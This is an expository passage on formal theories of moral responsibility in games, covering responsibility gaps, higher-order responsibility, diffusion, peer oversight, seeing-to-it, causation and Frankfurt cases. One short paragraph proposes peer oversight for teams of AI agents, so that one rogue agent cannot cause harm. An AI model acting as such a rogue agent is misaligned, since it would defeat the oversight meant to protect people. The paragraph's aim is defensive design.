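Counting a second kind of responsibility, seeing to an outcome, can also close a gap. If the board moved first in the clemency game and denied Barry Beach's petition, nobody had the power to free him, but the board saw to it that he stayed in prison. In *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, Qi Shi proves that these two kinds of responsibility leave no gap in any sequential game with two agents. If φ is true at the end and was not inevitable at the start, at least one agent either could have prevented φ or saw to it. Shi's definition says that an agent sees to φ if the agent could guarantee φ at every point on the path and made the move that ruled out the last alternative.

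The proof is short.

1. Some move on the path ruled out the last outcome on which φ is false. Let b be the agent who made it, and a the other agent.
2. If b could guarantee φ at every point on the path, b saw to it.
3. Otherwise, at some point on the path b could not guarantee φ. With only two agents, who both see every move, this means that a could guarantee at that point that φ would be false. So a could have prevented φ and is responsible for not doing so.

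With three agents, the third step fails. If b cannot guarantee φ, the other two may be able to prevent φ only by working together. Beach's case is an example. In December 2014, after the board signalled that it would deny the petition, Montana's legislators introduced a bill that would let the governor grant clemency whatever the board decided. This makes the legislature a third agent, which moves first.

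| Legislature | Board | Governor | Beach | Responsible in either sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rejects the bill | denies | has no say | in prison | nobody |
| rejects the bill | recommends | refuses | in prison | governor |
| rejects the bill | recommends | grants | free | board; governor |
| approves the bill | has no say | refuses | in prison | governor |
| approves the bill | has no say | grants | free | governor |

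In the first row, no single agent could have freed Beach at any point. The legislature could have passed the bill, but the governor might then have refused clemency. No single agent saw to his imprisonment either. The board's move ruled out his release, but the board could not have guaranteed from the start that he would stay in prison, because the legislature might have taken the decision away from it.

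This is hard to accept, because the board denies the petition and keeps Beach in prison, just as it does in the two-agent game. The only difference is that the legislature had considered and rejected a bill, which hardly excuses the board. The board escapes blame because Shi requires that an agent could guarantee the result from the start. Without this requirement, no sequential game would have a gap, since somebody always makes the move that rules out the last alternative. Shi includes the requirement because otherwise a governor who grants clemency would count as having guaranteed a release that the board could have stopped.

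In reality, the Montana House of Representatives approved the bill in January 2015, and the governor granted Beach clemency in November.

### Responsibility for the gap

Even if nobody is responsible for a harm, somebody may be responsible for this gap in responsibility. In the first row of the table, the legislature could have avoided the gap by approving the bill, because the governor would then have been responsible if Beach had stayed in prison. The board could also have avoided it by recommending clemency, which would have passed the decision to the governor. Both are therefore responsible for the gap. Jiang and Naumov call this second-order responsibility for the harm.

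One can repeat this step. Let G₀ φ be φ itself, and let Gᵢ₊₁ φ be true if Gᵢ φ is true and no agent could have prevented Gᵢ φ. Shi proves that if φ was not inevitable, these gaps eventually become empty.

1. Suppose Gᵢ φ is true at some outcomes but not at all of them. Take a path to an outcome where it is false. On this path, some agent a made the move that ruled out the last outcome in the gap.
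2. Just before that move, the game could still have ended in the gap if a had moved differently. Let w be an outcome in the gap that a could still have allowed.
3. If the game ends at w, then a had a move that would have avoided the gap and did not make it. So a is responsible for the gap at w, and w does not belong to the next gap.

Each order therefore removes at least one outcome. If the game has N outcomes, φ is true on at most N − 1 of them, so none of these remain at order N − 1.

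Jiang and Naumov prove that order n is always enough in games where n agents each act once, in a fixed sequence. With ten agents who each make a yes-or-no choice, there are 1,024 outcomes, so Shi's bound is 1,023 and theirs is 10. Their main example uses three factories, each with 20 kilograms of pollutant, but gates work the same way. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carl act in that order, each sees the earlier choices, and one open gate is enough to flood the valley.

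| Gates | Responsible for the flood | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Only Carl opens | Carl | first |
| Ann keeps hers shut, Ben opens | Ben | second |
| Ann opens | Ann | third |

If Ann opens her gate, nobody can keep the valley dry afterwards. She could not have guaranteed a dry valley, or that someone would be responsible in the ordinary sense, because Ben might have opened his gate. But by keeping her own gate shut, she would have guaranteed that somebody was responsible at the first or second order. In every row, the responsible person is whoever opened the first gate, which is sensible.

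Second-order responsibility also differs from group blame. If Ann keeps her gate shut but Ben and Carl open theirs, the smallest group that could have prevented the flood is Ben and Carl, but only Ben has second-order responsibility. Jiang and Naumov see this as an advantage, since members of a blamed group can keep shifting the blame to one another.

However, these higher orders of responsibility do not make anyone to blame for the harm itself. If Ann had kept her gate shut, she would have ensured that someone could be blamed if the valley flooded, but she would not have prevented the flood. Suppose a manager must decide whether to appoint a safety officer and expects the only candidate to be too lazy to stop a leak. Appointing him closes the responsibility gap, because he will have the power to stop the leak and will be responsible if he doesn't. The manager then has no second-order responsibility,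 though the leak is almost as likely as before.

Sometimes the lack of a responsible person is itself what went wrong. In another of Jiang and Naumov's examples, nobody reviews a paper submitted to a conference. If the chair assigned it to a reviewer, the reviewer is responsible. If the chair assigned it to nobody, the chair has second-order responsibility, and if the chair was ill and had no replacement, there is a second-order gap. This form of blame suits the chair, whose job is largely to make sure that each task belongs to someone. It suits Ann less well, because the complaint against her is about the water.

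Higher orders also do not help when people choose simultaneously. In the original one-gate game, G₁ φ is true on exactly the same plays as φ, so preventing the gap means preventing the flood, which neither Ann nor Ben can do. G₂ φ is therefore true on the same plays too, as is the gap at every higher order.

To tell whether order 1 is enough, one has to check that for all combinations of choices that lead to the harm, there is an agent who had an action such that, for all later choices, the harm would not have occurred. This condition has three alternating blocks of "for all" and "there is", beginning with "for all". Logicians call the class of problems with this form Π₃. Each further order adds two blocks, and Jiang and Naumov prove that the problem for order d is Π_{2d+1}-complete, meaning it is at least as hard as every other problem in that class. There is no known efficient method for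 such problems, even when d is 1.

This is consistent with Shi's faster check, whose speed is measured relative to the size of the game tree. Jiang and Naumov describe the game by a formula, which can be short even if the tree is enormous.

### Too many responsible agents

Diffusion of responsibility, the opposite of a gap, occurs when more than one agent is responsible for the same outcome, as in the two-gate game when both gates are open. In their paper on sequential mechanisms, Jiang and Naumov treat diffusion as a defect, because people may blame each other or leave it to others to step in.

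Making agents act in turn can remove a gap, since those who act later know more and may gain the power to prevent the harm. Traffic rules about who gives way work like this. But acting in turn can also cause diffusion, where more than one agent is responsible. The salsa team has one woman and two men, and it needs the woman and at least one man to wear the same colour. If all three choose independently, nobody is responsible for the team's elimination. If the woman chooses first, either man can match her, so both men are responsible if neither does. If she chooses last, she alone can produce a match, and she alone is responsible if she doesn't. Choosing last is the only position for her that avoids both the gap and diffusion.

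Such an order does not always exist. The two-agent clemency game has a gap whichever side decides first. If two agents are both responsible when everyone chooses simultaneously, both remain responsible in any order, because an action that prevents the harm whatever the others do still prevents it when the agents act in turn.

Jiang and Naumov show that checking for gaps is Π₃-complete and that checking for diffusion is Π₂-complete, and so probably easier. The combined question, whether exactly one agent is responsible for every harm, is also Π₂-complete, which is surprising because one would expect it to be as hard as checking for gaps.

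Both defects are harder to avoid if every decision, good or bad, must have someone responsible for it. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* considers procedures that end in "yes" or "no" and calls someone a dictator at any point from which they can guarantee either answer. If everyone knows the earlier moves, a procedure has no gap exactly when every path passes through a point where somebody is a dictator. Naumov and Tao call such a procedure an "elected dictatorship". One half of the proof is easy because a dictator could have prevented whichever answer resulted, and so is responsible for it.

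For example, a dean can decide a question personally or pass it to a committee of three, which votes by secret ballot. No committee member can guarantee either answer, but the dean could have, so the dean is responsible even for the committee's decision. In a simplified US Senate, however, two senators vote and the vice president breaks ties. If the senators agree, nobody is responsible, because neither could have forced the opposite result and the vice president never had a chance to decide.

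*Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) similarly proves that if agents decide one after another and never share responsibility, the procedure must be an elected dictatorship. With two agents, it must be an outright dictatorship. A majority vote by paper ballot avoids diffusion of responsibility without a dictator, but only because no voter is responsible for anything.

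Usually only harms need someone to blame, so these theorems need not be discouraging. In the two-gate game, neither Ann nor Ben is a dictator, since neither can cause a flood alone. Even so, if the valley floods, at least one of them is to blame. No individual is to blame if the valley stays dry, but that outcome doesn't need a culprit.

### Three factories and three lakes

*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) studies how to divide control over a set of decisions so that someone is always responsible, if only harms matter. In its example, three factories must each dump a load of pollutant into a lake. Factory F1 can use lake A or B, F2 can use B or C, and F3 can use A or C. If two loads end up in the same lake, its fish die. The harm is the death of the fish in any lake, so a factory cannot escape blame by moving the damage from one lake to another.

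If the factories choose simultaneously, nobody is ever responsible, because no factory can guarantee that all the fish survive. Whatever F1 does, the other two may both choose lake C. Similarly, the others may both choose lake A whatever F2 does, and lake B whatever F3 does.

Now suppose they choose in the order F1, F2, F3, and each sees the earlier choices.

| F1 | F2 | F3 | Fish | Responsible |
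|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | die in A | F3 |
| A | B | C | survive | – |
| A | C | A or C | die | nobody |
| B | B | A or C | die | nobody |
| B | C | A | survive | – |
| B | C | C | die in C | F3 |

F3 is responsible for fish dying if the first two loads left it a safe lake to choose. If F1 chooses A and F2 chooses C, both of F3's lakes already contain a load, and some fish will die whichever it chooses. F2 made this inevitable, but could not have guaranteed the fish's survival by choosing B, because F3 might then have chosen A. Therefore, no individual is responsible in four of the six harmful outcomes.

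Merging companies can close the gap, but only if the right ones merge. If one company controls F1 and F2, it still cannot stop F3 from choosing a lake that already contains a load, so the gap stays the same. If one company controls F2 and F3, it can save the fish whatever F1 does. When F1 chooses A, the company sends the other loads to B and C, and when F1 chooses B, it sends them to C and A. Because the company can save the fish from the start, it is responsible for all six harmful outcomes.

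The merger gives F2 and F3 no new actions and leaves their joint power unchanged, but one management now chooses for both. List thinks a group needs this before it can be to blame. He also suggests that powerful organisations should have to show they are fit to bear responsibility before they receive a licence. The factory example shows that it matters which decisions an organisation controls as well as how it makes them.

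### Peer oversight

One responsible agent may not be enough protection if that agent is careless. Mohsen and Naumov define peer k-oversight as the property that at least k agents are responsible for every harmful outcome. With k = 1, there is no gap. With k = 2, every harm involves what Jiang and Naumov call diffusion, which here counts as a safeguard. The two views are compatible, since having two people who can stop an accident can be useful even if it makes the inquiry afterwards more difficult. But if people relax because somebody else can step in, the second person adds less safety than one would expect from k alone.

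To illustrate two-oversight, Mohsen and Naumov add three more factories, F4, F5 and F6, on the same pairs of lakes as F1, F2 and F3. The six act in order, and it now takes four loads to kill the fish in a lake. Suppose one agent controls F1 and F4, another F2 and F5, and a third F3 and F6. After the first three loads, there are two possibilities.

- Each lake has one load. Only two of the remaining factories can reach any given lake, so no lake can receive more than three loads and the fish are safe.
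- One lake has two loads, another has one and the last has none. Only the lake with two loads is in danger. Two of the remaining factories can reach it, and they belong to different agents. Either could save the fish by using another lake, so both are responsible if the fish die.

Two agents are enough for the same protection. Suppose one controls F1, F2 and F3 and the other controls F4, F5 and F6. If either agent spreads its loads evenly over the three lakes, no lake can receive more than three loads in total, so each agent could have prevented any harm.

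Mohsen and Naumov prove that whenever some division of control over the decisions achieves k-oversight, a division among just k agents does too. They also give an algorithm that decides whether such a division exists, and finds one if it does, in time polynomial in the number of decision points.

The algorithm gives each point in the game an index.

1. Points from which harm is inevitable, including the harmful outcomes, have index 0.
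2. A point without an index gets index 1 if it has a move to a point with index 0. A point also gets index 1 if all its moves lead to points that already have an index.
3. The same step gives the next points index 2, then 3, and so on. Points that never receive an index this way have index ∞.

K-oversight is possible exactly when every starting point has an index of at least k.

In the game with three factories, the six harmful outcomes have index 0. So do F3's decision points after the moves (A, C) and (B, B), where the fish will die whatever F3 does. F3's other two decision points have index 1, since each has one harmful move. Both of F2's decision points also have index 1, because F2 can doom the fish at each of them. Both of F1's moves lead to points with index 1, so F1's decision point, where the game starts, has index 1 too. The two outcomes in which the fish survive have index ∞. Because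 the starting index is 1, some division of control makes at least one agent responsible in every harmful outcome, but no division makes two agents responsible in all of them.

The index works because no move lowers it by more than 1, and at every decision point at least one move does not lower it. Suppose the starting index is at least k. For each i from 1 to k, let agent i control all the points with index i. The index is 0 at the end of any path to harm, so at some point on the path it must drop from i to i − 1. Agent i controls that point, so by always choosing moves that do not lower the index, agent i alone could have prevented the harm from the start. The same is true of all k agents, so all of them are responsible.

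For the converse, any division of control determines, for each point, the smallest number of agents responsible on any path from there to harm. This number has the same two properties, and Mohsen and Naumov show that no number with those properties can exceed the index. So if the starting index is below k, k-oversight is impossible. One can think of the index as the number of mistakes that must happen before harm results, and the construction gives each mistake to a different agent.

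For k = 1, the construction gives one agent control of every decision that matters. In the three-factory game, this agent controls F1, F2 and F3 wherever the fish can still be saved. A gap is therefore easy to close by concentrating power, and less concentration can sometimes be enough, as with the company that owns only F2 and F3.

Mohsen and Naumov propose peer oversight as a design principle for teams of AI agents. In their six-factory example, AI agents choose the lakes. With two-oversight, one rogue agent cannot cause harm if the others always use their chances to prevent it. With (k + 1)-oversight, the same is true of k rogue agents acting together. The theorem depends on the number of agents and not on how likely they are to fail together, so two copies of the same model, prone to the same mistakes, would meet its condition as well as two independent models.

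## Whether failing to prevent is enough for blame

Naumov and Tao's definition replaces the *only if* in the principle of alternative possibilities with *if and only if*. This makes a necessary condition sufficient as well, which the principle does not justify. A ticket is necessary for winning a lottery, but most people who have one lose. Likewise, someone can accept the principle and still hold that most people who could have prevented a harm are not to blame for it.

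### Good outcomes and missing duties

Suppose that in the one-gate game Ann and Ben both keep their gates shut and the valley stays dry. Ann could have prevented this by opening her gate, whatever Ben did, so she is individually blameable for the dry valley, and so is Ben. Yet neither is ever individually blameable for a flood, which is the harmful outcome.

The definition of "blameable" does not work for "praiseworthy" when the outcome is good, because someone can fail to prevent a good outcome without deserving praise for it. A traveller waiting on a platform could have pushed a stranger in front of a train, but deserves no praise for the stranger's safe journey home. People can also deserve praise for something they could not have prevented. In an example from Braham and van Hees, three walkers together lift a tree trunk off a trapped jogger, though lifting it takes only two. None of them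 could have prevented the rescue alone, since the other two might have managed it anyway, but each deserves some credit.

Harmful outcomes raise a different problem. Braham and van Hees discuss a case in which someone promises to water a neighbour's plant but doesn't, and the plant dies. The Queen of England could also have saved the plant by watering it. If the game includes her as an agent with this action, she is as blameable as the person who promised. Braham and van Hees leave her out, and they acknowledge that choosing a game already depends on moral expectations. Leaving her out gives the right verdict, but only because the modeller has decided in advance who is a candidate for blame.

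### Adding a standard of harm or duty

A defender can reply that the power to prevent is only one condition for blame. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, takes a similar view of responsibility, though his own definition starts from causation. He holds that responsibility comes before blame and praise, which also depend on whether the outcome was good or bad, whether it was better than the alternative, and how burdensome the agent's action was. Naumov and Tao have also moved away from the language of blame. They wrote of "being blamable" in 2021 but called the same notion "counterfactual responsibility" in their 2023 article.

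The simplest addition is a standard of harm. *Higher-Order Responsibility* uses a formula γ, the "deontic constraint", to describe what ought to be the case, such as that the fish survive. Agents are responsible only for violations of γ, so in the notation used here, B_a applies only to ¬γ. This removes blame for the dry valley but not the Queen's blame for the dead plant, because the plant's death is a harm.

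Excusing the Queen takes a standard of duty. For each agent a, let d_a mean that a did what a was obliged to do. Assume that d_a depends only on a's own action and that at least one action makes it true. One can then define wrongful failure to prevent φ as

W_a φ = φ ∧ N(d_a → ¬φ).

This means that φ is true but is false on every play where a does their duty, so a breached the duty. It also follows that a is blameable for φ in the original sense, because a had an action that fulfilled the duty and so would have prevented φ. The new formula changes several verdicts.

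- The Queen has no duty to water the plant, so d_a is true whatever she does. W_a φ would require φ to be false on every play, so she did not wrongfully fail to save it.
- A driver who steers into a parked car to avoid a child did not wrongfully fail to spare the car, because doing his duty meant hitting it.
- The lifeguard who could have rescued either of two swimmers, but not both, had a duty to rescue one. He wrongfully failed to prevent the two deaths taken together. He did not wrongfully fail to prevent the first swimmer's death in particular, since he could have done his duty by rescuing the second.
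- If Ann and Ben have a duty to keep their gates shut, and only Ann opens hers in the one-gate game, she wrongfully failed to prevent "the valley flooded and Ann's gate was open". Ben did not wrongfully fail to prevent "the valley flooded and Ben's gate was shut". Under the original definition, each was equally blameable for the corresponding statement.

The last result is a clear improvement, but Ann still did not wrongfully fail to prevent the flood itself, because Ben might have caused one even if she had done her duty. The logic also cannot determine what people's duties are. Some blame may not involve a duty, as when people blame someone for refusing a small favour.

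### Guaranteeing an outcome

The main rival to the power to prevent is seeing to it. The philosophers Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff studied this notion in 1990, and in 1995 John Horty and Belnap added the requirement that the result was not inevitable. Naumov and Tao (2021), in *Two Forms of Responsibility in Strategic Games*, adapt it to games. Leaving knowledge aside, agent a sees to φ on a play, written S_a φ, if

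1. φ is true on every play where a takes the same action as on this one, and
2. φ is false on at least one play of the game.

In the gate games, an agent can see to a flood without being blameable for it, or be blameable without seeing to it. In the one-gate game, Ann sees to the flood if she opens her gate, because that guarantees a flood whether or not Ben opens his, but she is not individually blameable. In the two-gate game, if both open their gates, each is blameable, but neither sees to the flood, since the other could have kept the valley dry.

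Naumov and Tao illustrate the difference with executions by shooting. A single executioner sees to the prisoner's death and is blameable for it. In a firing squad whose members all fire live rounds, every member sees to the death, but none is individually blameable, because the others' shots would have been enough to kill the prisoner.

Some squads also use blank cartridges. A US Army procedure from 1947 called for eight rifles, one to three of them loaded with blanks, placed at random in a rack. Naumov and Tao require that agents who see to something know, when they act, that their action will bring it about. No member of such a squad knows this, so nobody sees to the death and nobody is blameable for it. Yet each rifle has at least a five in eight chance of holding a live round. A definition that requires certainty treats a soldier who fires one like someone with no idea what the shot might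 do, though the two are hardly in the same position.

When the model includes the agent's knowledge, condition 2 can also take several forms. It could require that the outcome was avoidable, that the agent knew it was avoidable, or only that the agent did not know it was unavoidable. Naumov and Tao choose the last and weakest form because they think someone who shoots a terminally ill person, unaware that the person is about to die anyway, should count as seeing to the death.

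The notion of seeing to it avoids one problem with blameability. The person who drinks tea during an earthquake does not see to "an earthquake destroyed the city and I drank tea", because drinking tea does not guarantee an earthquake. But it has the opposite problem, because seeing to a statement implies seeing to any weaker one that was not inevitable, whereas blame for a statement extends to any stronger one that is true. If Ann sees to the flood, she also sees to "the valley flooded or it snowed", as long as that whole statement could have been false.

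Seeing to an outcome is not enough for blame either. The driver who steers into the parked car sees to the damage, and Ann sees to a good result if an open gate saves the crops. Seeing to an outcome is also not necessary for blame if the grandfather in Muscoy is to blame for the girl's death, since leaving the gun out did not guarantee that she would die.

### Defining blame through seeing to it

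Although the two notions give different verdicts, Naumov and Tao prove that one can define blameability in terms of seeing to it. In one-shot games where every complete action profile has an outcome, B_a φ is equivalent to

φ ∧ S_a ¬S_a ¬φ.

The formula is easiest to understand from the inside out.

1. S_a ¬φ means that a sees to it that φ is false. In other words, a actually prevents φ.
2. ¬S_a ¬φ means that a does not do this.
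3. S_a ¬S_a ¬φ means that a's action guarantees that a does not prevent φ in this way, and that a could have done so.
4. The first part of the formula adds that φ is true.

A person is therefore blameable for something exactly when it happens and they see to it that they do not prevent it. The table shows how this works for Ann in the two-gate game, where φ is "the valley floods" and S stands for S_Ann.

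| Ann | Ben | φ | S¬φ | ¬S¬φ | S¬S¬φ | φ ∧ S¬S¬φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| opens | opens | true | false | true | true | true |
| opens | keeps shut | false | false | true | true | false |
| keeps shut | opens | false | true | false | false | false |
| keeps shut | keeps shut | false | true | false | false | false |

Ann can never guarantee a dry valley in the one-gate game, so S¬φ is false in every row. She therefore inevitably fails to prevent the flood, so S¬S¬φ is also false in every row, and she is never blameable.

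To prove the first direction, suppose a is blameable for φ. Then φ is true on the actual play, so a's actual action does not guarantee ¬φ, and a does not see to ¬φ on any play with that action. But a also had an alternative action that rules φ out. On any play with this alternative action, a does see to ¬φ, so a's failure to see to ¬φ was not inevitable. Both conditions for S_a ¬S_a ¬φ therefore hold. Conversely, if S_a ¬S_a ¬φ is true, there is a play on which a sees to ¬φ. a's action on that play prevents φ whatever the others do, so if φ is true on the actual play, a is blameable for it.

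One cannot define seeing to it in terms of blameability, even with an added operator for what the agent knew beforehand. To prove this, Naumov and Tao compare two games in which Alice is the only agent and has three actions, which we can picture as buttons connected to an alarm. In both games, the first button always sets off the alarm, while the third may or may not. The second button works like the first in one game and like the third in the other.

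Alice presses the second button and the alarm rings. In one game she sees to it that the alarm rings, and in the other it rings by chance. But every formula built from B, the knowledge operator and basic statements about the alarm has the same truth value on this play in both games. B depends on which statements Alice can rule out by some action. In each game the second button duplicates one of the other two, so it doesn't change what she can rule out.

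Someone who makes a death certain seems more blameworthy than someone whose action might or might not lead to one, but B cannot express this difference if both could have prevented the death.

### Seeing to it when agents move in turn

The meaning of "seeing to it" is less clear in sequential games. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* finds neither of two existing notions suitable as a form of responsibility. On the strategic notion, agents see to φ if they follow a plan for the whole game that guarantees φ. Suppose the board in the clemency game denies Barry Beach's petition, so the governor never has to decide. If the governor had planned to refuse, he would have strategically seen to Beach's imprisonment. Shi objects that nobody else can observe this plan, and that holding the governor responsible for it would amount to punishing a thought.

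On the achievement notion, an agent sees to φ when their move rules out the last way for φ to be false. Shi objects with the example of a doctor who leaves a patient in mortal danger untreated for six days, then gives a reliable cure on the seventh. The treatment rules out the last possibility of death, but the doctor deserves no praise for guaranteeing the recovery, because the patient could have died on any of the first six days.

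This is why Shi requires both the decisive move and the power to guarantee φ at every point on the path. The doctor made the decisive move but did not keep this power while the patient went untreated.

The order of moves now matters in the gate games. If Ann moves first in the one-gate game and opens her gate, she alone sees to the flood. The flood is already certain when Ben opens his gate, so he neither sees to it nor could have prevented it. In the two-gate game, if both open their gates in turn, neither sees to the flood, although either could have prevented it. Ben's move makes the flood certain, but he does not see to it because, before Ann moved, he could not have guaranteed it.

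Shi proves that in sequential games neither form of responsibility is definable through the other. A small game shows why the earlier formula fails. A mayor gives the only key to a gate to either Ann or Ben, who then opens the gate or keeps it shut. At the start, nobody can guarantee a flood or a dry valley, so nobody ever sees to either. Formulas built from "the valley floods" using "not", "and" and S can therefore express only four conditions: the valley floods, the valley stays dry, a condition that always holds, and one that never holds. None of these is equivalent to Ann's counterfactual responsibility for the flood, which holds exactly when she receives the key and opens the gate.

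For the other half of the result, Shi uses games in which Ann and Ben take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. Let p be false if Ann stops at once or if nobody ever stops, and true otherwise. If Ben stops at the second turn, he makes the decisive move and Ann does not see to p. If Ben continues and Ann stops at the third turn, she does see to p. In a long enough game, a formula that uses only counterfactual responsibility cannot distinguish these two endings, because each use of the operator can make the formula sensitive to only one more move, counting back from the end. No such formula can therefore define seeing to p in games of every length.

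### Causing the outcome

Preventing an outcome and seeing to it both depend on what an agent's options guarantee, so neither has to match what the agent's action actually did. Beckers gives an example in which two assassins shoot at the same victim. The first bullet kills the victim, who collapses, so the second bullet misses. Although the first assassin plainly killed the victim, neither assassin could have guaranteed the victim's survival, and neither shot alone is a but-for cause of the death, because the second bullet would have hit if the first assassin had not fired.

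Joseph Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a definition of causation that gives this result. It describes a situation by variables, such as whether each assassin fires and whether each bullet hits. In the latest version, which Beckers sets out, certain facts cause an outcome if

1. the facts and the outcome are both actual,
2. changing the facts would remove the outcome, provided that some suitably chosen other variables keep their actual values, and
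3. no smaller part of the facts meets condition 2.

If no other variables need to be held fixed, this is the but-for test. In the case of the two assassins, we hold fixed that the second bullet missed. The victim would then survive without the first shot, so the first shot is a cause.

Naumov and Tao regard Halpern and Pearl's definition as another application of the principle of alternative possibilities. However, the definition holds the second bullet's miss fixed, and no agent could have brought about the resulting scenario. The first assassin could not have both held fire and made the second bullet miss.

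It is debatable whether responsibility should follow causation here. Beckers does not hold the second assassin responsible for the death, although the attempt is blameworthy. The survey *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) suggests there is reason to treat players alike if they acted the same way on the same information. By that standard, the assassins are equally responsible, because which bullet arrived first is luck.

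Halpern and Pearl's definition can also count too many things as causes. In Beckers's variant of one of their own examples, a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C shoots. C will shoot only if B does not. A loads the gun, B does not shoot, and C kills the prisoner. The prisoner would have lived if A had not loaded the gun and B had pulled the trigger, but neither change alone would have saved him. The definition therefore counts A's loading as part of a cause, even though B never fired the gun.

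### Braham and van Hees's conditions

Braham and van Hees make causation one of three conditions for moral responsibility in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, which appeared in the journal *Mind* in 2012. An agent is responsible for an outcome if

- the agent chose autonomously,
- the agent's action contributed causally to the outcome, and
- the agent had a reasonable opportunity to avoid contributing.

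They determine causal contribution with the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, which rests on the same idea as contributive responsibility. Any two of the three walkers are enough to rescue the jogger, and each walker is a necessary member of some such pair, so all three contribute.

The third condition also concerns an alternative, but not the power to prevent the outcome. Braham and van Hees compare actions by their "avoidance potential", which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe roughly as the probability that an action does not result in the outcome. But in the 2009 draft, it counts the cases in which the action does not *contribute* to the outcome, even if the outcome occurs. The table compares the resulting verdicts on the gate games with those of the other definitions.

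| Flood play | Individually blameable | Sees to the flood alone | Halpern and Pearl's cause | Responsible under Braham and van Hees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-gate game, both open | Ann; Ben | nobody | Ann's opening; Ben's opening | Ann; Ben |
| One-gate game, both open | nobody | Ann; Ben | the two openings together | Ann; Ben |
| One-gate game, only Ann opens | nobody | Ann | Ann's opening | Ann |

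Braham and van Hees's conditions agree with common sense in every row, since they hold responsible exactly those who opened a gate. Halpern and Pearl's definition nearly does, because Halpern also counts each part of a joint cause as a cause.

The conditions also fit the gun case, even if the boy counts as an agent. His shot and his grandfather's carelessness are together sufficient for the girl's death, and each is necessary for the set to be sufficient. Both therefore contribute to her death. Only the grandfather is responsible, because a four-year-old does not choose autonomously in the relevant sense.

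Braham and van Hees require a *reasonable* opportunity, which also builds in part of the standard that blameability lacks. In one of their examples, an armed man threatens to kill a driver unless the driver hands over the car. The man then uses the car in a bank robbery where people are injured. The driver could have refused, but nobody could reasonably demand it. Braham and van Hees do not say which alternatives are reasonable. A moral theory has to determine that, as it does d_a.

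Their avoidance condition can fail when avoiding a contribution makes the outcome more likely. Beckers imagines a bomb that explodes if either of two switches is on. It is wired so that if the first switch is on, the second contributes to the explosion only by being *off*. An assassin who controls the second switch thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that someone else will turn on the first.

| Second switch | Probability of an explosion | Probability that the assassin's choice causes it |
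|---|---|---|
| on | 1 | 0.4 |
| off | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The assassin turns the switch on, the other person does not, and the bomb explodes. Turning the switch on made the explosion certain, but Braham and van Hees's conditions excuse the assassin because that choice had the lower probability of causing an explosion. Beckers therefore gives priority to the probability of the outcome. Agents who caused an outcome are responsible if they believed that another action would have made it less likely. They are also responsible if another action would have left it equally likely but made them less likely to be its cause. This seems to give the right verdict on the bomb, and it leaves the verdicts on the gate games unchanged.

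### Requiring both causation and the power to prevent

Another option is to require both causation and the ability to prevent the outcome. *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures* (Karimian, Khan and Lespérance, AAAI 2026) proposes such a definition. It finds causes by replacing agents' moves with waiting and looking for the smallest sets of moves that would still have produced the outcome. Members of a coalition are causally responsible if they all contributed to the same chain of such moves. The coalition is strategically responsible if it could have avoided the outcome given the others' plans, which is the but-for reading. Combined responsibility requires both causal and strategic responsibility.

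In the main example, two killers each put half a lethal dose into a drink. A waiter serves it, and a guard who could have intervened does nothing. If the waiter had not served the drink, the second killer would have done so.

| Agents | Causally responsible | Strategically responsible | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two killers | yes | yes | yes |
| The waiter | yes | no | no |
| The guard | no | yes | no |

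Karimian and colleagues use these cases to prove that neither causal nor strategic responsibility implies the other. The combined notion correctly counts the killers as responsible, but it excuses the waiter for the wrong reason. Without the second killer's backup plan, the waiter could have prevented the poisoning by not serving the drink, and so would have had combined responsibility despite knowing no more about the poison.

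The combined notion also has trouble with overdetermination. Suppose Ann and Ben both open their gates in the one-gate game, where keeping a gate shut counts as waiting. Each opening forms a separate causal chain, so each agent is causally responsible alone, but the pair is not. But only the pair could have prevented the flood, so no coalition meets both requirements, even though Ann and Ben flooded the valley.

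The guard is the most important case for blame. Doing nothing is not a cause in this framework, so the combined notion excuses every pure omission, whether or not the agent had a duty to act. But a guard whose job is to stop poisoned drinks is in a different position from a diner who happens to notice the poison. Karimian and colleagues leave obligations to future work, suggesting that obligations might explain why a daycare worker is more responsible for a child than other bystanders. The formula W_a φ already distinguishes the guard from the diner if the guard had a duty to intervene and the diner did not.

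## Whether blame requires the ability to prevent: Frankfurt's counterexamples

A definition of blame can also mistakenly excuse people who deserve blame. Under Naumov and Tao's definition, nobody is individually blameable for an outcome they had no power to prevent, regardless of what they did or why. This requirement comes from the principle of alternative possibilities. Frankfurt argued in 1969 that this principle is false.

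### Jones and Black

Frankfurt begins with a case in which Jones decides to do something for his own reasons, and someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. Jones does it. Whether he is responsible depends on why he acted. If he panicked, forgot his earlier decision and acted only out of fear, he is not responsible. But if he acted only on his earlier decision, even though he would have given in to the threat, Frankfurt thinks he is as responsible as if nobody had threatened him.

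A defender of the principle can reply that Jones could still have defied the threat and taken the penalty. Frankfurt therefore changes the example. A man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but prefers not to reveal this unless he has to. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If it becomes clear that Jones will decide against the action, Black will use a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct control of his brain to make him decide on it and perform it. Readers may choose any method they think would leave Jones no alternative. As it happens, Jones decides on his own to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing.

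Philosophers call such examples Frankfurt cases. Frankfurt does not specify what Jones does, so suppose that Jones shoots a man called Smith.

1. Jones shoots Smith for his own reasons, and Black does not interfere.
2. Jones could not have done otherwise, because Black would have made him shoot.
3. Without Black, Jones would have shot Smith in the same way and for the same reasons, and he would have been responsible.
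4. Black's readiness to step in therefore does not help to explain what Jones did.
5. A fact that does not help to explain an action makes no difference to anyone's responsibility for it.
6. So Jones is responsible, although he could not have done otherwise.

The argument depends mostly on the fifth premise, which also accounts for the ordinary excuses that made the principle seem true. When people say "I couldn't help it", listeners assume that the inability explains the act. They would not accept the excuse from someone who knew that it didn't.

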